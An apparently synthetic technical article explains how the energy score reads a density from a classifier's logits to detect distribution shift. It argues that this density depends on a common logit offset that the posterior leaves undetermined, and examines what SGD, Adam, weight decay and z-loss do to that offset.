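# Using the density implicit in a classifier's logits to detect distribution shift

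## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and how detectors are measured

A neural classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and its accuracy on new examples from the same source is usually a fair guide to its accuracy in use. This is no longer true under distribution shift, when the inputs in use come from a different source than the training examples, such as a new hospital's scanner, a road at night, or an object that no training label covers. The classifier still assigns these inputs to one of its classes, because those are its only possible outputs.

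Engineers want to detect unfamiliar inputs. Some detectors do this without a second model, by treating the raw numbers a classifier computes on the way to its answer as an estimate of how common similar inputs were in the training data. The best-known example is the energy score, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. How far these detectors can be trusted depends on several separate claims, which require some terms to be defined first.

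### From logits to class probabilities

The last layer of a classifier outputs one real number per class. These numbers are the logits. A logit can be negative or larger than one, so it is not a probability. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of them all:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$, and $p(y|x)$ is the posterior, the probability of class $y$ given the input.

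Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their sum is 11.11, and the posterior is 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same posterior, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the sum of exponentials would be about 22,000 times larger.

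Training usually adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a horse. Bishop (1995) explained in *Neural Networks* that softmax and cross-entropy belong together because, when both are used, the outputs of a well-trained network approximate the true posterior probabilities.

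### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Most classifiers rely on the assumption that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption and gives the example of a food classifier whose users violate it by uploading selfies. The selfies are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data.

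Semantic shift introduces classes that the classifier never trained on, while covariate shift changes how members of the existing classes look. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, that leaves the relation between input and label, $p(y|x)$, unchanged. Usage varies, so comparing papers requires checking how each one defines these terms. For instance, Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, counts the arrival of new classes as a form of covariate shift.

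Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should react to covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues for detecting covariate shift as well as new classes. A driving system needs to flag a bicycle if it has never seen one, and it also needs a warning at nightfall, when the objects are familiar but performance will probably drop. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, argue that the classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog and the detector should let it pass. When they counted such altered images as familiar, all the current methods struggled. Neither position seems wrong, because a blurry dog needs an alarm only if the classifier mislabels it, and how strange the image looks does not determine whether that happens.

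Benchmarks divide OOD inputs into near and far. In the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022), near OOD data differ from the training data only in their classes, while far OOD data also have an obviously different style. The usual training set is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and truck. Its near OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, contain photographs of other objects. Its far OOD sets include handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and landscapes.

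ImageNet-1K has a thousand varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues found that meaning alone did not clearly separate near OOD sets from far ones. They instead sorted the sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" therefore means little more than "hard for the detectors of the time", and the finding that detectors do worse on near OOD images partly follows from how the sets were sorted.

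### The largest softmax probability

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the oldest simple detector for deep networks. This detector flags an input if the largest softmax probability, often called the network's confidence, falls below a threshold. For the cat photograph above, that probability is 0.67. Any quantity compared with a threshold in this way is called a detection score.

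Bishop had already described the same rule as the "reject option", but for a different purpose. Where two classes overlap, the posterior should be split between them, and it might be better to send a doubtful medical image to a human expert. Hendrycks and Gimpel added the empirical claim that the same number also tends to be lower for inputs from a different distribution than the training data.

An obvious worry is that networks can be very confident about nonsense. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images by evolutionary search, mutating them at random and keeping whatever raised a network's confidence. Against a digit classifier, fewer than 50 generations produced images that looked nothing like digits but were labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. A classifier trained on ImageNet was harder to fool. Mutating individual pixels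 for 20,000 generations raised the median confidence across classes to only about 22%, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. A search that favoured regular patterns raised the median to 88% in 5,000 generations. Because the searches selected images for high confidence, they show that such images are possible but are much weaker evidence about what a camera is likely to produce.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a common type of network, unfamiliar inputs that get high-confidence predictions can be found without a search. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. A network built from such units divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. As an input is scaled up, it moves away from the origin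 along a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit, and softmax pushes the largest probability towards 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. It doesn't directly cover images, because it requires inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values can't.

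Hendrycks and Gimpel found a milder version of the problem when they fed random noise to a digit classifier and got a mean confidence of 91%. Their detector still separated the noise from real digits fairly well, because the digits tended to score even higher. Detection depends more on the order of the scores than on their size, and the standard measures reflect this.

### AUROC and FPR95

Take ten inputs, five familiar and five OOD, with a detection score for each. Higher means more familiar.

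| Inputs | Detection scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.93, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random OOD one, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Here the familiar input has the higher score in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

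An alarm, though, needs a threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. With only five familiar inputs, that means accepting all five, which puts the threshold at 0.60. Three of the five OOD inputs score above that, so FPR95 is 60%. If the detector could flag the lowest-scoring familiar input, the threshold would rise to 0.90 and the detector would accept only one OOD input. FPR95 is sensitive to the lowest-scoring familiar inputs in a way that AUROC is not.

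FPR stands for "false positive rate". *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats familiar inputs as the positives, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepted, rather than a false alarm. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) instead treats OOD inputs as the positives, so the false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches a set share of the OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues also use this second convention. On the toy list, catching all five OOD inputs means flagging everything at 0.93 or below. That also flags two familiar inputs, for a rate of 40%, compared with 60% under the first convention. AUROC is the same under both.

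These measures make sense of the noise result, in which a mean confidence of 91% went together with an AUROC of 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel got 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes, and 0.85 for the digit classifier against letters in various typefaces. The weakest result, an AUROC of 0.61, was for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, which could barely tell weblogs from newspapers.

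Zhang and colleagues later ran the same detector under more uniform conditions. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.88 for near OOD images and 0.91 for far ones, and on ImageNet-1K it was 0.76 and 0.85. Far images were not always easier to detect, however, since on CIFAR-100 the AUROC was 0.80 for near images and 0.78 for far ones.

A detector that scores around 0.9 is less useful as an alarm than that figure suggests. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports an FPR95 of 34.7% for the largest-softmax detector when a CIFAR-10 classifier is given Tiny ImageNet images. If that detector were set to flag one familiar image in twenty, it would miss about a third of the unfamiliar ones.

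### Density, and an argument in four premises

A probability density describes how concentrated probability is around each value in a continuous range. If a random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1, its density is 10 throughout that range, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The probability of landing in an interval is the density multiplied by the interval's width, or the integral of the density over the interval if the density varies. Here, the probability of landing between 0.02 and 0.05 is 10 × 0.03, or 0.3. The probability of hitting any exact value is zero.

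The same holds for an image, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. As Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, the density at a single image has no meaning as a probability. It is useful for comparing images, because it is higher where the training data are plentiful and lower where they are sparse. An unnormalised density, which is proportional to the density but does not integrate to one, ranks inputs just as well.

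Density carries information that the posterior lacks. Bishop works through the case of two classes whose inputs are single numbers spread in bell curves of equal width. If the centres are at −1 and +1, the standard deviation is 1 and the classes are equally common, then at $x = 1$ the posterior for the right-hand class is 0.88 and the density of inputs is 0.23. At $x = 6$ the posterior is above 0.9999, and the density is lower by a factor of about 300,000. The posterior is correct, because an input there that came from one of the two classes almost certainly came from the right-hand one. But the posterior does not reflect how rarely either class produces such an input, so a detector based on the largest probability would accept the point as familiar.

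Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed estimating the density of the training inputs and distrusting the network wherever that density is low, because the network had too few training examples there to learn from. He wanted a way to show that a network would remain reliable in routine use, and he considered novel inputs an important source of error. He tested the procedure on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Estimating the density ordinarily requires a separate generative model, trained to represent the inputs themselves, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that modern models of this kind can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to their own training data. A density computed from the classifier's logits could allow Bishop's test without the extra model.

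The case for relying on such a density as a safety alarm has four premises:

1. The logits of an ordinary classifier define a density over inputs.
2. That density resembles the density of the data on which the classifier trained.
3. Unfamiliar inputs fall where the density is low.
4. Flagging those inputs makes the system safer.

The alarm needs all of these conditions to hold, and each can fail independently. A function can be a valid density without resembling the data distribution. Even a density that matched the data exactly would miss an unfamiliar input in a region where the density is high. Some definitions exclude this case. Zhang and colleagues, for example, formally count a distribution as OOD only if its probability mass lies where the familiar distribution has almost none. A detector that found every unfamiliar input would still do little for safety if most of what it flagged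 were blurry photos of dogs that the classifier had already labelled correctly, or if nobody could act on the warning in time.

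## How a classifier's logits define a density over inputs

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and ignores their overall level. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues proposed using that level to read a density over inputs from an ordinary classifier's logits, without changing the network.

### The derivation

A joint density $p(x,y)$ describes how common it is for the input $x$ and the class $y$ to occur together. It can't be negative, and its total over all inputs and classes has to be one. The exponential of a logit is always positive, so Grathwohl and colleagues define the joint density as

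$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\int \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}\,dx$$

where $Z$, the normalising constant, is the number that makes the total equal one. Each input belongs to exactly one class, so adding up the joint density over the classes gives the density of the input alone:

$$p(x)=\frac{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}{Z}$$

Dividing the joint density by this gives the probability of the class given the input. $Z$ appears in both and cancels:

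$$\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

This is softmax again, so the joint density agrees with the classifier on every prediction.

The density $p(x)$ obtained in this way is the classifier's implicit density. The term follows Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, who apply it to the density of inputs within a single class. Its logarithm is

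$$\log p(x)=\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}-\log Z$$

and the first term on the right is the log-sum-exp of the logits. For the cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the log-sum-exp is 2.41. Adding 10 to every logit raises it to 12.41 and makes the implicit density at that photograph about 22,000 times higher.

The first equation is a definition, and the derivation does not require $e^{f_y(x)}$ to match how often $x$ and $y$ occur together. Grathwohl and colleagues could choose this definition because it is consistent with softmax, but many other definitions are equally consistent.

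### The energy score

The word "energy" comes from physics, where high-energy states are improbable. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes models that assign each configuration of their variables an energy, which is low when the variables fit together well. The Boltzmann distribution gives a configuration with energy $E$ a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$. Under the definition above, the energy of an input paired with a class is minus the logit of that class, and the energy of the input alone is minus the log-sum-exp of the logits.

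*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* uses this quantity with one adjustable setting, a positive number $T$ known as the temperature:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

The energy score is $-E(x)$, so a higher score means a more familiar input. At the usual setting of $T=1$, it is the log-sum-exp of the logits. It is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. This formula is still standard, but the sign varies between papers. For example, *TriScore* (2026) keeps the minus sign and calls the result the energy score, so a low score means a familiar input.

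### Earlier definitions

The connection between softmax and densities is as old as the name "softmax". Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, went in the opposite direction, from densities to the posterior. He assumed that the classes were equally common and divided each class's density, $p(x|y)$, by the sum of all the class densities. The result is the posterior, which depends only on the relative sizes of the densities.

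An experiment in Bridle (1990), *Probabilistic Interpretation of Feedforward Classification Network Outputs*, also suggests that a good classifier can be a poor density model. The inputs were pairs of acoustic measurements from ten classes, and the model represented each class by a bell curve of fixed width. Such curves describe the data best when each is centered on its class average. Training for classification moved them away from the averages and raised accuracy on new data from 68% to 78%.

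Dai, Lu and Wu (2014), in *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, and Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Generative ConvNet*, started from a network's class scores, as Grathwohl and colleagues later did, but defined one density per class:

$$p(x|y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}\,q(x)}{Z_y}$$

Here $q(x)$ is a reference density shared by all classes, such as Gaussian white noise, in which every pixel is drawn independently from a bell curve. The network's scores raise or lower $q(x)$ to produce the density of each class.

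This definition gives each class its own constant $Z_y$, so recovering the posterior requires the relative sizes of these constants and the frequency of each class. Xie and colleagues absorb both into an extra number that the classifier learns for each class. Grathwohl and colleagues use a single $Z$, which cancels in the posterior. Their definition also has no explicit reference density, which matters far from the data.

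### Why the posterior never fixes the density

Take any posterior $p(y|x)$ and any density $q(x)$ that is positive everywhere, and construct the logits

$$f_y(x)=\log p(y|x)+\log q(x)$$

Suppose a classifier's logits are $\log p(y|x) + \log q(x)$, so their exponentials are $p(y|x)\,q(x)$. The posterior sums to one over the classes, so the exponentials sum to $q(x)$, which is the classifier's implicit density. Dividing by that sum returns $p(y|x)$, so the classifier still predicts the intended posterior.

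Since $q$ was arbitrary, the same cat, dog and horse classifier could define the density of its training photographs, of house numbers or of random noise. All three versions would have the same accuracy and cross-entropy loss on any data set.

The term $\log q(x)$ is a common offset, a function of the input added equally to all logits. Common offsets are also the only freedom that the posterior leaves. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) includes a proof that two sets of logits with the same softmax output can differ only by a constant added to every logit. The constant may be different for each input, which makes it a function of $x$. Any classifier's logits therefore split into two parts:

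$$f_y(x)=\log p(y|x)+\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The first part is the log posterior and the second is the energy score. The output of a ten-class network has ten degrees of freedom, of which nine determine the posterior and the remaining one determines the implicit density. Grathwohl and colleagues say their method uses this "extra degree of freedom".

Dai and colleagues had already pointed out in 2014 that subtracting any function $g(x)$ from all the class scores preserves the posterior, and that the choice of $g$ corresponds to the choice of reference density. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) concludes from this freedom that the energy score used for detection need not reflect the density of the data.

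*A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) notes that adding the same offset to all of an input's logits changes the energy by exactly that amount but does not affect any uncertainty measure computed from the softmax probabilities alone. Accuracy, cross-entropy loss and the match between confidence and error rate also depend only on these probabilities, so testing a classifier's predictions cannot show whether its implicit density is right.

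Knowing one class density would remove the freedom, because the posterior determines the ratio between any two class densities, up to a constant that depends on how common the classes are. Xie and colleagues use this when they introduce a "base category" whose images come from the white-noise reference and whose score they fix at zero. An ordinary classifier of cats, dogs and horses, however, has no class with a known density.

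Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* that uncontrolled offsets can also harm detection in practice. They studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, with a detector that mixes each node's energy score with those of its neighbours. An offset can make a node's score extreme without affecting its predicted class, and the mixing then spreads the extreme value. They added two training penalties, one to keep the sum of the logits similar across nodes and one to keep their overall size similar. On the Cora graph, with unfamiliar nodes created by altering the links, FPR95 fell from 73% to 26%. Both penalties were used together, so this improvement doesn't measure the harm done by offsets alone.

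### An example with two bell curves

Suppose that the inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes. One class follows a bell curve centred at +2 and the other a bell curve centred at −2, both with variance 1. The formula for the bell curve gives the logarithms of the joint densities:

$$\log p(x,\text{right})=2x-\frac{x^2}{2}-2-c$$

$$\log p(x,\text{left})=-2x-\frac{x^2}{2}-2-c$$

where $c=\log(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about 1.61. Everything after the first term is the same in both lines, so softmax discards it. A classifier with the logits $2x$ and $-2x$ has exactly the right posterior. It still mislabels 2.3% of inputs, because the curves overlap, but no classifier can do better.

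The energy score of these logits is another matter.

| Input $x$ | Posterior for the right-hand class | Energy score of $(2x,-2x)$ | Energy score after adding $-x^2/2-2$ | True density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −1.31 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | above 0.9999 | 8.0 | −2.0 | 0.027 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 20 | −32 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The raw score is highest at $x=10$, even though a sample of a billion inputs would almost certainly contain none near that value. Adding the common offset $-x^2/2-2$ to both logits changes no prediction, and it makes the score equal to the logarithm of the true density plus 1.61 at every input, so the score now ranks inputs by their true density.

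These two versions of the classifier would flag opposite kinds of input. If each accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the raw score flags numbers within about 0.4 of zero and accepts all others, however large. The corrected score flags numbers more than about 3.6 from zero. The raw score also ranks inputs in the same order as the largest softmax probability, since both increase with distance from zero, so in this example the energy score adds nothing to that older detector without the offset.

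Knowing that the classes are Gaussian is also not enough to determine their densities from the posterior if their variance is unknown. Bridle observed that a model could assume the wrong variance, place the centres far from the true ones, and still have a posterior of the correct form. For instance, Gaussians with variance 4 centred at ±2 give exactly the same posterior as Gaussians with variance 1 centred at ±0.5.

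### The normalising constant

Computing $Z$ is infeasible for images because it requires a sum over every possible image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so if each value can take 256 levels, the sum has $256^{3072}$ terms.

A detector doesn't need $Z$, however. The ratio of the densities at two inputs $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}=\frac{\sum_k e^{f_k(a)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(b)}}$$

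so the energy score ranks inputs in the same order as the implicit density. For the same reason, an offset that is the same for every input has no effect. In the example above, the $-x^2/2$ does all the work and the $-2$ could be left out.

The missing constant $Z$ matters when comparing networks. LeCun and colleagues warn that energies are in arbitrary units, so those of two separately trained models may not be on the same scale. $Z$ also changes whenever the weights do, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out. So a score of 12 from one classifier can't be compared with a score of 12 from another, and a threshold chosen before retraining may be wrong afterwards.

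*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* justifies using the score by the cancellation of $Z$, and describes the score as "linearly aligned with the log likelihood function". This is true by definition if the likelihood is the implicit density, but it doesn't follow that the score is aligned with the density of the data. For example, a classifier with logits $2x$ and $-2x$ has a score that is linearly aligned with its own implicit log density on any bounded range, yet it scores $x = 10$ above $x = 2$ even if most of the data lie near 2.

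### ReLU networks far from the data

Cancelling $Z$ requires $Z$ to be finite. For the logits $2x$ and $-2x$ on the whole real line, $Z$ is infinite because $e^{2x}+e^{-2x}$ grows without limit in both directions. These logits therefore define no density, although the energy score is just as easy to compute and its values don't indicate the problem.

Networks built from ReLUs can fail in the same way. Hein and colleagues showed that each logit eventually changes at a constant rate along any straight line outward from the origin. At a large distance $t$ along such a line, the logit for class $k$ is therefore $a_k t+b_k$, where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are constants, and the energy score approaches a straight line whose slope is the largest $a_k$. If that slope is positive, the exponential of the score grows without limit. The slope changes continuously with direction, so the same happens in neighbouring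 directions and the integral diverges.

A linear classifier always has such a direction (unless its weights are all zero), because reversing the direction reverses the sign of every slope. In a deeper network, reversing the direction doesn't necessarily reverse the slopes, so all of them could be negative both ways. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, analyses a design in which the last layer has only negative weights and receives its inputs from ReLUs. Those inputs can't be negative, so if any of them grows along a line, every logit eventually falls and the unnormalised density goes to zero. Ordinary classifiers don't have this guarantee, because their last-layer weights have both signs.

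A more general fix is to multiply the density by a Gaussian. *Relational Neural Markov Random Fields* (2021) does this to keep its densities finite on unbounded inputs. The logarithm of a Gaussian falls with the square of the distance, which eventually outweighs any linear growth. The white-noise reference used by Xie and colleagues has the same effect, and they note that their density would not be integrable without it. Multiplying by the Gaussian adds the same term, $-|x|^2/2\sigma^2$, to every logit, where $\sigma$ sets the Gaussian's width. With $\sigma=1$, this is the term that corrected the example.

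Making the network less confident far from the training data does not necessarily improve the density. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose posterior probability dominates as inputs move away from the data. This requires the extra logit to increase relative to the others, and the energy score can rise or fall as that happens.

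$Z$ doesn't diverge for images, because pixel values are bounded and a network's logits stay finite over that range. Inputs without natural limits, such as some physical measurements, need a bound or an offset for the implicit density to exist.

Limiting inputs to a bounded range makes the density valid but doesn't make it match the data. If the inputs in the two-class example are limited to numbers between −10 and 10, the logits $2x$ and $-2x$ define a proper density, but about 86% of its probability lies within one unit of either end. The range from −4 to 4 contains nearly 98% of the data but only about six millionths of the density's probability.

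The first premise, that an ordinary classifier's logits define a density over inputs, is therefore true for bounded inputs. It is also true for an untrained network with random weights. The density ranks inputs, but the ranking depends on an offset shared by all of an input's logits, which the posterior does not determine. Whether the ranking is related to the data depends on which offset training happens to produce.

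## What ordinary training does to that density

The second premise is that the implicit density resembles the density of the training data. Testing this premise requires knowing what common offset the logits have after training. For the simplest optimisers, a short calculation gives it.

### The loss does not depend on the offset

For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

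$$L=-f_y(x)+\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

An offset added to every logit cancels between the two terms of the loss, so it leaves the loss unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k$ for a wrong class and $p_k-1$ for the correct one. For the cat photograph with posterior 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the derivatives are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to zero. The gradient therefore changes the logits relative to each other but has no component that changes their average.

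The same holds for the weights of the last layer. This layer receives a vector of features $h(x)$ from the layers below and computes each logit as $w_k\cdot h(x)$, where $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$. (Most networks also add a constant to each logit, but the average of these constants is the same for every input and can't affect a ranking.) Averaging over the classes gives

$$\bar f(x)=\bar w\cdot h(x)$$

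so the mean logit depends on the class weights only through their average, $\bar w$. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, use this identity to study language models, which are classifiers over possible next tokens. They note that subtracting $\bar w$ from every class vector changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

The gradient for $w_k$ is the derivative for logit $k$ multiplied by $h(x)$, so the gradients of all the class vectors also sum to zero. Gradient descent moves each vector by the same multiple of its gradient, so the sum of the vectors does not change, even if each one moves a long way.

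Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this as a conservation law, like those that physicists derive from symmetries. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, is then the only influence on the average:

$$\bar w(t)=e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar w(0)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The right-hand side does not depend on the images, the labels or the task.

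Kunin and colleagues checked the formula on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet for 100 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images. The sums of the final-layer weights followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. Adding momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, mostly changed only the time scale, but very strong momentum made the sums oscillate, as the theory predicted.

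How close the average gets to zero depends on $\lambda$ and $t$. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, so that schedule amounts to about 39,000 steps, or $t\approx3{,}900$. At the end, 68% of the initial average would remain with $\lambda=10^{-4}$, and about three billionths would remain with $\lambda=5\times10^{-3}$. But the average also starts out small if the initial weights are random with mean zero, because the average of $K$ class vectors is then shorter than a typical one by a factor of about $\sqrt K$, which is 3 for ten classes and 32 for a thousand.

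Research on neural collapse also suggests that the class vectors sum to zero. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when training continues after the classifier has stopped making errors on its training set. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) summarises the original experiments, in which the features of each class converged to a single point and the class vectors lined up with a "simplex equiangular tight frame". This is a set of equally long vectors that sum to zero and point as far away from each other as possible, such as three arrows in a plane at 120° to one another.

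*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that every global minimum of cross-entropy with weight decay has this arrangement. The proof treats the features as free variables that the optimiser can set directly, instead of outputs that a network has to compute from images. The result is good evidence that training moves features towards this arrangement, but weaker evidence of how close a particular network gets to it.

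### When the class weights do not sum to zero

Without weight decay, nothing pulls $\bar w$ back towards zero. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) shows more generally that weight components that don't affect the loss settle at a finite value. The mean logit is then partly left over from the random initial weights. Retraining the classifier from a different random start would change this part of the implicit density, even if the predictions came out the same.

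Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, breaks the conservation law. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. The gradients still sum to zero across classes, but the updates generally don't, because each gradient is divided by a different number. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, prove that stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum, keeps the average vector fixed and that Adam shifts it.

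They also measured the shift by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. In language models with 125 million parameters, this ratio was between 0.67 and 0.82 with Adam, and 0.01 or 0.02 when the token vectors were trained with stochastic gradient descent instead. In models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, Adam gave ratios between 0.40 and 0.45.

An image classifier trained with Adam probably drifts less than this. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the shift to large differences in token frequency, which give the token vectors gradients of very different sizes. A data set with equally common classes lacks most of that imbalance. The language models also used the same vectors to represent input tokens, which complicates the comparison.

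Rounding errors can also break the law. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied long training runs without regularisation, including image classifiers on CIFAR-10, in *Grokking or Glitching?*. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct logit exceeds all others by more than about 16, the computer rounds the derivative for the correct class to exactly zero. The tiny derivatives for the wrong classes stay nonzero, so the derivatives no longer sum to zero. The average class vector then drifts opposite to the average feature vector. Each makes the other grow, and their lengths can increase exponentially.

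In this state, even the logits of the correct classes became deeply negative. When the network labels a training image correctly, the correct class has the largest logit. The energy score exceeds that logit by at most $\log K$, so it must have been deeply negative too. Read as a log density, the score would mean that the model assigned steadily lower density to its own training data. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic was enough to remove the sudden jumps in the loss that this process caused.

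Engineers who train large language models have had to control the offset. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) recounts that the developers of PaLM, a Google language model, ran into output logits that grew without limit. They added z-loss, a small penalty on the squared log-sum-exp, which equals the squared energy score. A network could reduce this penalty to zero without changing any prediction if its offset made the log-sum-exp zero at every training input. Its implicit density would then be the same at all of those inputs.

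Stollenwerk and colleagues propose subtracting the average class vector after every training step, which keeps the mean logit at zero for every input. They compared this centring with other remedies across 70 combinations of model size, learning rate and architecture. Centring prevented the serious instabilities. Weight decay alone helped only a little, so it can't be relied on to remove the offset in a model trained with Adam. The correction in *TriScore* doesn't remove the offset either. It subtracts each class's average logit over a set of familiar images, and these averages are the same for every input, whereas the common offset varies between inputs.

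### The energy score as a function of the posterior

If the logits do average zero, the energy score contains no information beyond the posterior. This follows from an identity in Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*. They start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and apply it to the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every class a probability of $1/K$, and the posterior $p$:

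$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)=\sum_k\frac1K\log\frac{1/K}{p_k}=\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}-\bar f(x)-\log K$$

The second step uses the fact that $\log p_k$ is the logit of class $k$ minus the log-sum-exp. Rearranging gives

$$\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)+\log K+\bar f(x)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the posterior, the second term is a constant, and the third is the mean logit. When the mean logit is zero, the right side simplifies to $-\frac1K\sum_k\log p_k$. This is the average loss the classifier would have on the input if every label were equally likely to be correct. It is high when the classifier assigns most classes a probability near zero.

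The energy score can still differ from the largest softmax probability, because it depends on the whole posterior. The table gives the score for three posteriors over three classes, assuming the logits average zero.

| Posterior | Largest probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.98 | 3.08 |
| (0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001) | 0.98 | 4.38 |
| (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001) | 0.90 | 3.87 |

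The first two inputs have the same largest probability and differ only in how the remaining 2% is divided, but the implicit density is 3.7 times higher at the second because the classifier gives the third class a lower probability there. The third input has a higher energy score than the first even though the classifier is less confident about it. These differences don't depend on how often such inputs occur in the data. With only two classes, the whole remainder goes to one class, so the energy score and the largest probability rank inputs identically, as they did for the two bell curves with logits $2x$ and $-2x$.

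This changes how to read a well-known illustration in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, which compares a CIFAR-10 image with a house number from SVHN. The same classifier gives them largest probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. If the logits average zero, the whole difference in energy could come from the posterior rather than from information that softmax discards. The scores would then require only that the other nine classes have typical probabilities (geometric means) of about 0.000004 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.0004 for the house number, which is compatible with the largest probabilities given. A detector that uses only the largest probability loses this difference, but one that used all ten could recover it.

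Even if the energy score detects shift better than the largest softmax probability, that alone is therefore not evidence that it measures density. A simple check is to subtract each input's mean logit from its logits and run the detector again. If it performs equally well, the common offset was not helping, and the detector was working from the posterior.

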